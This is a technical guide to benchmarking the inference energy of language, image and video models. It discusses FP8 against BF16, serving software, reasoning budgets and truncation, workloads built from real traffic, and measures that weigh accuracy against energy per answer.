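FP8 nearly always saves energy under saturated serving. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of BF16 and FP8 versions, each on the same hardware. The FP8 version used 27% less energy on average, and less in all but one pair. Its median benchmark score was 0.15 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The energy saving ranged from 16% on the RTX 5090 to 31% on the RTX PRO 6000. Niu and colleagues found a saving of about 30% for Llama 3 405B at batch sizes of 128 and 256.

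At small batch sizes the result reverses. Chung, Wu and colleagues compared the two formats across several models and tasks:

| Batch size | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Median change with FP8 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% | +13% to +56% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12% to +32% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −29% to 0% |

With few requests, the conversions use more energy than the faster arithmetic saves. These results are compatible with those of Yang and Armour, whose servers admitted at least 256 requests at a time by default.

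Other 8-bit methods can do even worse with few requests. Delavande and colleagues compressed models to 8-bit integers with a common tool and ran them on an H100 without a batching server. Decoding often took two to three times as much energy as with 32-bit numbers. The AI Energy Score leaves already compressed models in their own format and runs them at batch size 1, so such a model may rank below an uncompressed one that it would beat on a busy server.

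The AI Energy Score uses 32-bit numbers for nine of its ten tasks, which probably exaggerates how much more energy large models use on tasks with long inputs, such as summarisation. Delavande and colleagues found that moving from 32 to 16 bits cut prefill energy by up to a factor of four for larger models but made little difference for the smallest.

It is more useful to test each model in the version a buyer would deploy, and to list the format beside the result, than to require one format for every model. A single format would not solve the problem because some models, including GPT OSS, come only in a compressed version.

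### Serving software

Two tests with the same GPU and batch size can still give different energy results if they run different software. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that vLLM would use 73% less energy than an unoptimised program to process a set of recorded chat requests, and 38% less for a set of coding requests. Niu and colleagues found that vLLM used 25% to 40% less energy per token than Hugging Face's Transformers library, but about three times as much during prefill, when the model processes the prompt. The most efficient software for long prompts with short answers could therefore differ from the most efficient software for chat.

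The same batch size can affect energy use differently in different programs. Older software pads every prompt in a batch to the length of the longest, and the GPU uses energy to process the padding. With Llama 3.1 8B, Delavande and colleagues found that a padded batch of 16 used nearly 25% more energy per useful prompt token than a batch of 2. Continuous batching avoids this padding.

Software improvements also help some hardware more than others. Fernandez and colleagues measured an improvement of 30% on an A100, 13% on an RTX 6000 Ada and 2% on an older A6000 from compiling the model's code in advance. A missing software feature can also put just one model at a disadvantage. When Chung, Wu and colleagues tested Qwen 3 Coder 480B, vLLM could not split the FP8 version across GPUs in the usual way, so it used more energy than the BF16 version at every batch size. A later release of vLLM could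 reverse that result without any change to the model.

### When the order carries over to other hardware

These reversals seem to conflict with Yang and Armour's finding that hardware barely changes the order of models. They ran 47 serving configurations on four NVIDIA platforms: the RTX PRO 6000, the GH200, the GB10 and a pair of older RTX A6000s. The A6000s used about twice as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000, and the GH200 used 23% to 39% less. But the rank correlation between the RTX PRO 6000 and each other platform was 0.99, and the Pareto fronts for accuracy and energy differed by at most one model.

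This is probably because the test kept constant most of the conditions that cause reversals. Every platform had about 96 GB for the model, so no model that fitted easily on one was short of memory on another, which is why Phi-3 Mini fell behind. All ran saturated with no limit on delay, whereas the H100 beat the B200 mainly under a tight limit. The platforms also answered the same questions, and a model that writes long answers on one GPU does so on others.

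The configurations also differed widely in energy use. On the RTX PRO 6000, one Granite model with reasoning on used about 27 times as much energy as a Gemma model with reasoning off. A GPU change that roughly halves or doubles every model's energy use can't reverse a gap that large.

The order of models close together in the ranking is less certain. With 47 configurations, a rank correlation of 0.99 still allows a typical shift of about two places. One cause is that the GH200 used between 0.61 and 0.77 times as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000, depending on the number format, so the energy use of two models in different formats could change by about 26% relative to each other. If such models differ by less than a quarter on one machine, the difference may disappear or reverse on another.

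*Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) also found that models kept fairly consistent efficiency across a wider range of machines. Its evidence is weaker, because it says only that any one model's efficiency differed between machines by at most a factor of 100.

A ranking is likely to hold on another GPU if the following conditions are met on both:

- Every model fits in memory, with plenty of room left for KV caches.
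- The servers are similarly busy and have similar limits on delay.
- The hardware and software support each model's number format equally well.
- The models answer similar requests at similar length.

If one of these fails, the buyer should retest at least the leading models. Even if the AI Energy Score's H100 ranking holds on another GPU at batch size 1, it may not hold on a busy H100. Hugging Face cautions that results from other hardware may not match its own and keeps them off the leaderboard.

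Less is known about chips from other makers. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, notes that many energy-saving techniques have been tested mainly on NVIDIA GPUs and that it is unclear whether the savings carry over to other processors. Yang and Armour's 0.99 also comes only from NVIDIA hardware.

### Settings to fix and report

The tester should fix the hardware, the load and the delay limit, then run each model at the best batch size those conditions allow. Power limits and clock speeds should also be fixed, because they can shift the time–energy front. Yang and Armour left the power limits at their defaults, which is sensible if the buyer will do the same.

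| Setting | What to fix | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | The type the buyer will use, or one with similar memory | Type, memory, power limit and clock settings |
| Number of GPUs | The number that gives each model its lowest energy within the buyer's budget | Number, how they share the work, and any weights kept outside GPU memory |
| Load | Saturated for a busy service; one request at a time for a personal device | Limit on batch size and average number of requests actually running |
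| Delay | One limit for all models, per token or per response | Measured time per token, time to the first token and total time |
| Number format | The version the buyer would deploy | Format of the weights, and whether the GPU calculates in it directly |
| Software | The same program and version for all models | Version, type of batching, caching and speculative decoding |

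## Fixing the task, the prompts and the reasoning budget

Two models can swap ranks even when the hardware, load and software stay the same, because a ranking applies only to the work the models did in the test. In December 2025, the AI Energy Score leaderboard listed Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B at 4.2 Wh per 1,000 queries for ordinary text generation and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B at 11.8 Wh. With reasoning on, Hunyuan used 1,479 Wh and Qwen used 547 Wh.

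### Energy by type of task

Chung, Wu and colleagues ran models on B200s and found that, averaged across the models, a problem-solving response with reasoning on took 25 times as much energy as a conversational response with reasoning off. The problem-solving responses were about 10 times as long, and each token took about 2.6 times as much energy. You therefore can't tell from a chat ranking which model will use the least energy on hard problems, where the length of the reasoning matters far more.

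Pictures and videos in the prompt also raise energy use. In tests of three sizes of Qwen 3, adding an image multiplied energy per token by 1.1 to 5.2, and adding a video multiplied it by 1.3 to 15. Chung, Wu and colleagues give three reasons:

- The model has to run an extra network, the encoder, that turns the picture into tokens.
- The encoder and the longer input take up GPU memory, which can limit the batch size.
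- The CPU has to cut the picture or video into tiles before the GPU can start.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the CPU was the bottleneck. It did not send requests fast enough to fill the KV cache, so a faster GPU would only have been idle for longer.

The increase varies so much between models that their ranking on text does not reliably predict their ranking on images. The figures are per token, so the increase per response also depends on how long each model's responses to images are.

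### Where the prompts come from

Testers can write artificial prompts, borrow benchmark questions or replay requests from a real service.

Artificial prompts let the tester control length exactly. Fernandez and colleagues cut passages of up to 32,000 tokens from books and fixed the answers at 8 or 64 tokens, then fixed the prompt length and varied the answer length. Decoding energy rose in proportion to answer length. Prefill energy hardly rose while prompts were short and batches small, because the GPU had capacity to spare. This method shows well how a server behaves, but the tester can't score the answers, because the passages contain no question to answer, or learn how long the answers would have been if their length hadn't been fixed.

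Benchmark questions have correct answers, so one run can measure both energy and accuracy. But competition mathematics problems are rare in everyday use and produce much longer answers than typical requests. Models may also have seen old questions during training. Yang and Armour included the 2026 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and a recent set of programming problems partly to reduce that risk.

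Logs of real traffic look quite different from either. Fernandez and colleagues summarised three logs, two from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and one called BurstGPT:

| Log | Median prompt (tokens) | Mean prompt | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BurstGPT | 215 | 257 | 7 | 35 |
| Azure chat | 928 | 1,632 | 41 | 106 |
| Azure code | 1,930 | 2,511 | 8 | 23 |

The conversational answers in ML.ENERGY's tests averaged 717 tokens, nearly seven times the Azure chat mean. The Azure chat prompts are more than four times as long as the AI Energy Score's text-generation inputs, which average about 370 tokens. A model that processes prompts efficiently but generates long answers could do well on the Azure code log and badly in ML.ENERGY's chat test.

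The answer lengths in logs come from whichever model was running at the time, so replaying the logs makes every candidate write answers as long as that model's. These logs also come from papers published in 2024, so they probably contain very little reasoning. The best workload for a buyer is a sample of the buyer's own prompts, with each candidate model writing its own answers.

### Fixed or free answer length

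Some tests force every model to write the same number of tokens. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Hugging Face (2025) compared them with models from other families, including Phi, Gemma and Qwen, on 100 prompts with the output set to 25, 50 and 100 tokens. With length fixed, the result is essentially a ranking by energy per token, and it leaves out the extra energy that wordier models would normally use on longer answers.

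The AI Energy Score seems to do the same with a much lower limit. A Hugging Face settings file for the first version's text-generation test sets both the minimum and the maximum output to 10 tokens. At that length, the model makes one pass to read the prompt and about nine more to write a few words, so the output is much shorter than a typical chatbot answer.

The December 2025 results suggest that the ordinary text-generation test still tightly limited output length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 18.4 Wh per 1,000 queries with reasoning off, or 66 joules per query. An H100 draws about 120 watts even when idle, so each query lasted at most 0.55 seconds. The model's roughly 14 billion parameters take up 28 GB at 16 bits, and an H100 needs at least 8 milliseconds to read them from memory for each token. The model therefore can't have written more than about 65 tokens per query, and probably wrote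 far fewer.

ML.ENERGY and Yang and Armour let each model generate text until it stops on its own, up to a maximum length. The measured total includes the extra energy used by wordy models, as a buyer's electricity bill would, but it doesn't show whether a model ranks badly because it is inefficient or because it writes a lot. AI World's *How output length shapes AI’s energy footprint* (2025) argues that energy per request is misleading without the output length. Publishing the average length beside the energy solves this problem.

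### What reasoning mode costs

Yang and Armour isolated the effect of reasoning better than the other studies did. They compared 44 pairs of configurations with the same weights, hardware and questions, one with reasoning off and the other with it on. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. It raised the average benchmark score by a median of 4.5 points and a mean of 6.3, but lowered it in eight pairs.

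All eight were Qwen models. The median change across the 14 Qwen pairs was a loss of 0.7 points, compared with gains of 12.0 for the GLM models and 20.6 for NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Models that already scored well without reasoning tended to gain less from it, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The choice of machine had no detectable effect on the gain in score or the extra energy.

The AI Energy Score's 30-fold average is much higher, and ML.ENERGY's factor of 25 is close to it, because both comparisons changed more than the reasoning mode:

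| Comparison | Energy with reasoning, relative to without | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Armour | 3.7 times | Nothing |
| Chung, Wu and colleagues | 25 times | The task |
| AI Energy Score | 30 times | Some of the models, and probably the output limit |

In Yang and Armour's tests, models with reasoning turned off could still write out their workings on a hard problem, and often needed to. If the AI Energy Score stopped ordinary answers after about 10 tokens, it compared full reasoned answers with only the opening words of ordinary ones. Energy per token varies little with length at batch size 1, so the 514-fold increase for Phi-4-reasoning-plus would correspond to roughly 5,000 tokens against 10.

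Google's gemma-3-4b-pt is further evidence of this. It is a base model, trained to continue text but not to answer questions, and Gemma 3 models have no reasoning mode. Yet it appears on the reasoning list at 11,811 Wh per 1,000 queries, 343 times its figure for ordinary text generation. Most likely, the reasoning test allowed long outputs and the model kept generating text.

The ratio also varies widely between models. Five small models appear on both lists, and their ratios range from 46 for Qwen3-0.6B to 697 for SmolLM3-3B, all above the published average of 30. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which can't switch reasoning off, used only 1.6 times as much energy at high effort as at low. The average itself is in some doubt, because a version of the article by Metz and Bass from the day before gave it as 100.

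For a buyer deciding whether to switch reasoning on for hard questions, a factor of 3.7 is the better starting point. The factor could be far higher for simple questions. According to Metz and Bass, the AI Energy Score's prompts included questions such as which team won the Super Bowl in a given year. A model can answer that in a few words, so even brief reasoning makes the output many times longer.

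Testers also need to check that the reasoning setting took effect. *AI Energy Benchmarks*, a software package on PyPI for running these tests, has to handle each model family separately. SmolLM3 and Hunyuan take an instruction in the system prompt (the hidden text that precedes the user's), Qwen takes a software parameter, and Nemotron has reasoning on by default and must be instructed to turn it off. Reading a few raw outputs is the surest way to tell which mode a model was in.

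### Output budgets and truncation

Every test needs an output budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may write for one request, because a model stuck in a loop could otherwise run forever. A response is truncated if the model reaches that maximum before it has finished. An early version of ML.ENERGY allowed only 512 tokens and warned that some responses might be cut off. That limit was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it would stop most reasoning models before they reached an answer.

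Yang and Armour allowed 32,000 tokens for competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming, 16,000 for general knowledge and the easier mathematics set, 8,000 for instruction following, and 4,000 per turn for tool use. With reasoning on, the share of truncated requests still rose from 3% to 17%, and they counted those without a final answer as wrong.

This explains at least part of Qwen's poor results. For the four Qwen configurations that lost the most from reasoning, between 25% and 62% of requests ran out of tokens. Yang and Armour estimated the scores the models might have reached with unlimited budgets by dividing each score by the share of requests that finished. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 25 are truncated, its adjusted score is 60 / 0.75 = 80. With this adjustment, the four configurations would have scored between 78 and 88.

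The adjustment is an upper bound. It assumes the model would have answered unfinished questions correctly as often as finished ones, although the unfinished ones are probably harder. It also adds no energy for the tokens needed to finish them.

Yang and Armour then reran four reasoning configurations with budgets of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Raising the budget above 32,000 tokens increased AIME 2026 scores by 7 to 25 points and programming scores by 6 to 21, and used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of the four on AIME 2026 at 32,000 tokens and first at the largest budget. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so chance could explain a small lead, but it is a less likely explanation for a move from last to first.

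The energy needed to gain each extra point by raising the reasoning budget varied greatly between models. In the last doubling of the budget, each extra AIME point took 1 Wh for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 239 Wh for GLM-5.3-Flash. On programming, each extra point took 5 Wh and 1,869 Wh, respectively. The GLM model is much larger and ran on eight H100s, while Nemotron ran on a single consumer GPU, so part of the gap comes from size and hardware.

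A tight reasoning budget distorts the measured energy as well as the score. Suppose one model would need 60,000 tokens to solve a hard problem and another needs 30,000. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, the first model fails after using only about half the energy it would have needed to finish. In a ranking by energy alone, the two would look almost equally efficient.

The test should use the same reasoning budget as the buyer's service will. If users won't wait for more than 8,000 tokens, the test should stop there too, and a low score is fair for a model that can't finish within that limit. A buyer with no such limit should raise the budget until truncation is rare, or at least publish the share of truncated answers beside each result.

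### Why late tokens take more energy

In the same four reruns, each token near the end of the longest outputs took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as one in the first 8,000, mainly because of the KV cache. In the invented example at the start, a GPU with 40 GB free could hold about 150 texts of 1,000 tokens but only four of 32,000 tokens.

The server logs show this happening. The cache stayed almost full throughout, but the number of requests running at once fell to between 19% and 37% of its starting value. The GPUs still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power but produced only 19% to 46% as many tokens per second as at the start. If power falls to 90% and speed to 30%, each token takes 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 times as much energy. In many models, each new token also takes more work as the text grows.

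A truncated response is therefore especially wasteful, because it includes the tokens that use the most energy and often gives no answer. The higher energy use of late tokens also makes it less reliable to estimate energy by multiplying a token count by a fixed energy per token. In a widely quoted estimate from Microsoft researchers, *Energy Use of AI Inference*, 15 times as many tokens take 13 times as much energy. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, gives later figures from the same work of 0.31 Wh for a typical 300-token answer and 3.91 Wh for a 5,000-token one. Energy per token falls slightly in both versions, whereas it more than doubled in measurements by Chung, Wu and colleagues. These measurements are better evidence of how length affects energy use on a busy server, because the Microsoft figures come from estimated throughput. The size of the increase depends on how much memory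 is free.

### Settings for image and video models

Image generators have no output budget, but the number of steps and the size of the picture play a similar role. The image models that Chung, Wu and colleagues tested had 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, ran 20 to 50 steps by default and differed 20-fold in energy per picture.

Hunyuan-DiT 1.2 used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, even though it has only 19% as many parameters. It ran 50 steps while the larger model ran 28, but the extra steps can't fully explain the result, because each of its steps must still have used at least 56% as much energy as one of the larger model's. Cutting Hunyuan-DiT to 28 steps would reduce its energy per picture by nearly half, perhaps enough to put it below the larger model, but might also make the pictures worse.

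The AI Energy Score's image list shows the effect of picture size. Stable Diffusion XL used 1,640 Wh per 1,000 pictures, while SDXL Turbo, an equally large version of the model, used 386 Wh. By default, Stable Diffusion XL makes pictures of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and Turbo makes pictures of 512 × 512. The fourfold difference in pixels nearly accounts for the difference in energy.

That does not reflect Turbo's main advantage: its developers trained it to make a picture in one to four steps instead of dozens. At 386 Wh per 1,000 pictures, each picture took about 1,390 joules, or two seconds of an H100's full power, which is far too much for a few steps at that size. The benchmark probably ran Turbo with the same number of steps as the original, so a buyer who follows the developer's instructions should use much less energy than the leaderboard shows.

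The energy used to generate a video depends on both the number of frames and their size. HunyuanVideo used four times as much energy to generate 720p clips as Wan 2.1 14B used to generate clips at only 480 by 832 pixels.

A buyer who will use the default settings should compare models at those settings. A buyer who needs clips of a particular size and length should set both to the same values for every model, but use the number of steps each developer recommends. Using the same number of steps for every model would penalise those designed to need only a few.

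### Building a workload that matches your own use

A buyer can build a suitable test from a few weeks of traffic:

1. Sort the requests into kinds that differ in prompt length, answer length or difficulty, such as short questions, document summaries and coding problems. Count how many there are of each.
2. Draw a random sample of real prompts from each kind, including the longest. If privacy rules forbid this, write replacements of similar length and difficulty.
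3. Choose the reasoning mode and output budget for each kind as the service would. Testing every request with reasoning on makes sense only if every request will run that way.
4. Use each developer's recommended sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Where none existed, Yang and Armour used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.
5. Let each model write its own answers, and record energy, answer length and the truncated share for each kind.
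6. Multiply each kind's energy per request by its share of the traffic and add the results.

If only the lengths of past requests are available, the method of Fernandez and colleagues gives a rough total. They round each prompt and answer length up to a power of two, group requests with the same pair of lengths, and measure one full batch from each group. The total is

E = sum over groups of (N / B) × E_batch

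where N is the number of requests in the group, B is the largest batch that fits in memory and E_batch is the energy of one batch. If a group has 6,000 requests and the server handles 60 at a time for 2 Wh per batch, the group takes 100 batches and 200 Wh.

This method leaves out answers of more than 512 tokens. Over 1% of answers in the Azure chat log were longer, and the longest answers use the most energy, so a service with reasoning switched on would need groups that cover longer answers. The answer lengths also come from the old model, so it is worth running at least a small sample of prompts on each candidate to see how much it writes.

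The weights in the last step can decide the ranking. On the new GPU, the invented model A uses 100 joules per customer question and B uses 150, but a long mathematics problem takes A 3,000 joules and B 2,000. In this example, both answer well enough.

| Share of mathematics problems | Model A, joules per request | Model B, joules per request | Lower energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 3,000 = 158 | 0.98 × 150 + 0.02 × 2,000 = 187 | A |
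| 10% | 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 3,000 = 390 | 0.90 × 150 + 0.10 × 2,000 = 335 | B |

The two models tie on energy use when mathematics makes up about 4.8% of requests. More than nine requests in ten are customer questions, but the rare hard problems use so much energy that they determine which model ranks first. A buyer whose share of mathematics requests is near 5% should treat the models as equal on energy, or send the mathematics to B and everything else to A.

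If both kinds of request will share a server, the buyer should also run them together once. Long answers take up cache memory that short ones could have used, so the real total may be higher than the weighted sum.

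## Bringing accuracy into the comparison

The calculation for models A and B assumed that both answer well enough. More often, one model uses less energy and another gets more answers right, so the buyer needs a rule for weighing energy use against accuracy. Researchers use several such rules, which can produce different winners from the same data.

Suppose a buyer tests five invented models on the same questions and the same hardware:

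| Model | Energy per answer, E | Accuracy, p | Correct answers per Wh, p/E | Energy per correct answer, E/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 0.1 Wh | 20% | 2.00 | 0.50 Wh |
| Small | 1 Wh | 70% | 0.70 | 1.43 Wh |
| Medium | 3 Wh | 65% | 0.22 | 4.62 Wh |
| Large | 5 Wh | 90% | 0.18 | 5.56 Wh |
| Max | 25 Wh | 95% | 0.04 | 26.3 Wh |

E is the average energy per answer, whether right or wrong, and p is the share of answers that are right. Medium is worse than Small on both measures, but each of the other models could be the best choice for some users. Mini ranks first on energy alone and Max on accuracy alone.

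### A minimum accuracy, then the least energy

The simplest rule is to drop every model below a minimum accuracy and take the one that uses the least energy among the rest:

lowest E among models with p ≥ p_min

Small ranks first when the minimum accuracy is 60%, Large when it is 80%, and Max when it is 92%. MLPerf Power also sets a minimum accuracy, but it compares machines rather than models.

This rule suits a buyer who knows the minimum accuracy the job needs. The buyer doesn't have to decide how much energy a percentage point of accuracy is worth. The drawback is that accuracy above the minimum doesn't count, so a small change in the minimum can greatly change energy use. Raising it from 90% to 91% replaces Large with Max and multiplies the energy by five.

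Real models show similar jumps. In each of the three hardware groups that Yang and Armour tested, the highest score came from a configuration with reasoning on, but one with reasoning off came within five points and used a quarter to a sixth of the energy. A buyer should therefore try several minimum scores before settling on one.

The minimum should also apply to each important kind of request, because an average can hide poor accuracy on one kind. If three quarters of the requests are easy and a model gets 95% of those right but only 35% of the hard ones, its average is 80%.

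### Accuracy per joule

Another common rule divides accuracy by energy. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics problems, uses a version of this rule that divides the total number of correct answers by the total GPU energy, giving correct answers per watt-hour.

By this measure Mini is the best of the five models, with nearly three times Small's figure and 11 times Large's. But few buyers would consider Mini more efficient than Large for a help desk, because it would get 800 of 1,000 questions wrong, while Large would get 100 wrong. Mini would use 100 Wh to answer those questions, and Large would use 5,000 Wh.

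Dividing accuracy by energy favours weak models, because accuracy can't exceed 100% while energy use can differ between models by a factor of hundreds. A more accurate model ranks higher only if its energy use is greater by a smaller factor than its accuracy. For example, a model with 90% accuracy ranks above one with 70% only if it uses less than about 29% more energy. Even a perfect model ranks below one that is right half the time if it uses more than twice as much energy. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a program that guesses at random gets about 25% right with almost no energy, so it would probably rank first.

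#### The 1,200 image classifiers

The same bias appears in a much larger set of real models. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024), in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, measured 1,200 models that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set. They found that a tenfold increase in energy raised accuracy from about 40% to 80%. The next tenfold increase raised it only to 87%, and the one after that to 90%.

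| Energy per picture, relative to the first row | Accuracy | Percentage points per unit of energy | Extra energy for each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 | – |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.87 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.09 | 300 |

The classifier that is wrong more often than right has the highest accuracy per unit of energy, five times that of the next classifier. But simply choosing the most accurate model is also hard to justify, because the last column shows that a point gained between 87% and 90% takes more than 1,000 times as much extra energy as a point gained between 40% and 80%. For most uses, the sensible choice is probably a model somewhere in the middle, which a ranking by accuracy per unit of energy will never put first.

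*The Hidden Joules* (Yang and Armour, 2025), the published version of this work, added an efficiency score and a web application in which users can compare the models on accuracy and energy. Separate figures are more useful than a single ratio because users can see how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a low-energy classifier.

### Accuracy per watt

A measure called intelligence per watt divides accuracy by power:

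intelligence per watt = accuracy / average power in watts

This differs from dividing by energy, because energy also depends on how long the work takes. A device that draws 100 watts for 10 seconds uses 1,000 joules, and one that draws 400 watts for 2 seconds uses 800. If both get 80% of answers right, the first scores 0.008 per watt and the second 0.002. The first looks four times as good even though it uses 25% more energy.

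The study that introduced the measure covers more than 20 models on eight kinds of chip, mainly at batch size 1, as Yang and Armour note. Its questions are half a million chat requests and half a million reasoning problems, and other language models judged most of the answers. The best single model that could run on local hardware, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.3% of the questions successfully. The headline figure of 88.7% is for a collection of local models, and reaching it would require sending every question to a model that can answer it.

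In the study's results, the choice between watts and joules changes which model ranks higher. On a B200, Qwen3-8B was right 57.5% of the time and scored 0.00227 on intelligence per watt, while Qwen3-32B was right 69.5% of the time and scored 0.00275. Dividing accuracy by score gives about 253 watts for both models. If every model draws the same power, intelligence per watt ranks them by accuracy, so Qwen3-32B comes out ahead. Measured per joule, Qwen3-8B scores 47% higher because it finishes sooner.

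The difference also affects comparisons between machines. On a set of tasks that an agent carries out in a computer's command line, MiniMax-M2.5 gave these results:

| | Eight H100s | Mac with an M4 Max chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.7% | 37.5% |
| Average power | 1,151 W | 295 W |
| Energy per task | 2.3 kJ | 6.6 kJ |
| Accuracy per watt (× 1,000) | 0.345 | 1.271 |

The Mac scored 3.7 times higher per watt, but it used 2.9 times as much energy per task and completed slightly fewer tasks. It also ran a compressed version of the model, so the comparison wasn't between identical versions.

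Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 for the best local model on the best local hardware of each year. A factor of 3.1 came from better accuracy and 1.7 from lower power. These factors don't measure how much less energy an answer takes, because they leave out the time per answer. The power figures also need some caution, because dividing accuracy by intelligence per watt gives about 170 watts for GPT-OSS-120B on the M4 Max but about 350 for the Qwen models on the same machine.

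The study also reports accuracy per joule, which is more useful for an electricity budget but depends heavily on batch size. On one B200, Qwen3-8B got 33% more accuracy per joule than GPT-OSS-120B at batch size 1, but GPT-OSS-120B got 26% more than Qwen3-8B at batch size 64.

Accuracy per watt is a reasonable measure when speed doesn't matter and power is the limit, as in a phone that would overheat or a building with a fixed electricity supply. It is the wrong measure for battery life, because a battery stores a fixed amount of energy, so the number of answers it can power depends on the joules each answer takes.

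### Energy per correct answer

Energy per correct answer, E/p, is the reciprocal of accuracy per joule, so it always produces the same ranking. Mini is first again, at 0.5 Wh. But E/p has a precise meaning in one situation, when a user can recognise a wrong answer and try again until one is right.

The first attempt uses E. A second attempt is needed with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected total is

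E + (1 − p)E + (1 − p)²E + … = E / p

Small uses 1 Wh per attempt and is right 70% of the time, so a correct answer takes 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 Wh on average. Mini needs five attempts on average, at 0.1 Wh each, for a total of 0.5 Wh. If checking answers takes no energy or effort and the delay doesn't matter, Mini is the best choice.

This calculation holds only if the user detects every failure and each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, regardless of earlier failures.

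Programming comes closest to meeting the first condition, because automatic tests catch many errors. Even then, checking uses energy, and if each check uses C, the expected total becomes (E + C) / p. A check that uses 1 Wh, perhaps because another model reads the answer, raises Mini's figure from 0.5 to 5.5 Wh and Small's from 1.43 to 2.86 Wh. Small has the lower expected total whenever a check uses more than about 0.26 Wh.

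The second condition often fails because some questions are harder than others. A model with 70% accuracy might have a 70% chance on every question, or it might always solve 70% of the questions and never the rest. In the latter case, retrying only wastes energy. If the user gives up after five attempts, Small uses an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 Wh per question, or 3.1 Wh per solved question, and still solves only 70% of the questions. Most models probably fall between these extremes. A buyer can estimate where a model falls by rerunning the failed questions a few times and counting how many it then solves.

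Switching models may help when retries don't. The buyer could send every question to Small and pass only the failures on to Large. This would use 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 Wh per question on average, half of what Large uses alone. This too works only if someone can detect the failures. It would solve 97% of questions if Large did as well on Small's failures as on everything else, but those questions are likely to be harder than average.

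#### What a correct mathematics answer takes

Yang and Armour calculated energy per correct answer for all their configurations. On the AIME competition problems, it ranged from 0.54 to 815 Wh. The highest values came from models that got almost nothing right, and excluding those below 5% accuracy reduces the maximum to 50 Wh. The lowest value came from a configuration that scored below 80%, so choosing by this ratio alone would again mean accepting a weaker model.

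Comparing only models of similar accuracy removes most of this bias. Among the 29 configurations that scored at least 80%, energy use per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, a 33-fold difference. gpt-oss-120b used the least, at medium reasoning effort on a single workstation card, and GLM-4.7 used the most, with reasoning enabled on eight H100s.

The hardware accounts for part of that gap, but most of the 33-fold spread probably comes from the models. When Yang and Armour ran one set of models on four platforms, including that workstation card, the highest energy use was only about four times the lowest. Within each five-point band of accuracy from 40% to 90%, the highest energy per correct answer was still 12 to 36 times the lowest.

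Across the benchmarks, the rank correlation between accuracy and energy per correct answer was weak (0.12 to 0.37), so a buyer can't assume that a model that uses more energy per correct answer is more accurate.

### When nobody notices the errors

Many wrong answers go unnoticed until they do harm. A customer might follow bad advice from a help desk, for example. Retrying is impossible in this case, and the buyer needs to put a cost on the error itself:

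expected cost per answer = E + (1 − p) × L

Here L is the cost of one unnoticed error, expressed as an amount of energy. For Small and Large, the expected costs are

Small: 1 + 0.3 × L

Large: 5 + 0.1 × L

The two are equal when 0.2 × L = 4, so L = 20 Wh. Large is better if L is higher than that. In general, the more accurate of two models is better when L is greater than the difference in energy divided by the difference in accuracy. That threshold is the extra energy needed for each extra correct answer.

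The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Cost of an error, L | Best model |
|---|---|
| Below 1.8 Wh | Mini |
| 1.8 to 20 Wh | Small |
| 20 to 400 Wh | Large |
| Above 400 Wh | Max |

Medium never wins, because Small uses less energy and makes fewer errors.

The hard part is choosing L. Sometimes an error directly causes more energy use. If every wrong answer from the help desk led to a follow-up that took another 25 Wh to resolve, L would be 25 Wh and Large would be the best choice.

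More often, a wrong answer loses money or causes harm. At the electricity price of $0.20 per kWh that Yang and Armour use, 20 Wh costs 0.4 cents and 400 Wh costs 8 cents. A company that loses 10 cents per wrong answer and cares only about its electricity bill should therefore choose Max. The thresholds would be several times higher if the company also counted the GPUs, which cost much more than their electricity, and higher still if it valued lower emissions at more than the price of the power. Even so, an error in medicine or lending could easily do enough damage that energy use should matter only when choosing between models of almost equal accuracy.

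Some models decline to answer when they are unsure, and a refusal usually does less harm than a wrong answer. The buyer can give refusals a separate cost:

expected cost per answer = E + w × L + r × R

where w is the share of wrong answers, r is the share of refusals and R is the cost of a refusal. *Inherited Weights* (2026), which discusses credit decisions, health triage and public services, warns against reporting accuracy only on the questions a model chose to answer. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 right, its accuracy on answered questions is 90%, but it has helped with only 36% of the total. Its energy for the other 60 questions still counts.

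### Weighted sums and combined ratings

A weighted sum converts accuracy and energy to a common scale and adds them:

score = w × a + (1 − w) × e

The weight w sets how much accuracy matters. To calculate a, the tester assigns 0 to the least accurate model, 1 to the most accurate and values in between to the others. For e, the model that uses the most energy gets 0 and the one that uses the least gets 1.

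With equal weights, Large comes first among the five models. But the scale depends on which models are in the test, and removing one can reorder the others:

| Model | Score with Max in the test | Score without Max |
|---|---|---|
| Mini | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Small | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Large | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Max | 0.50 | – |

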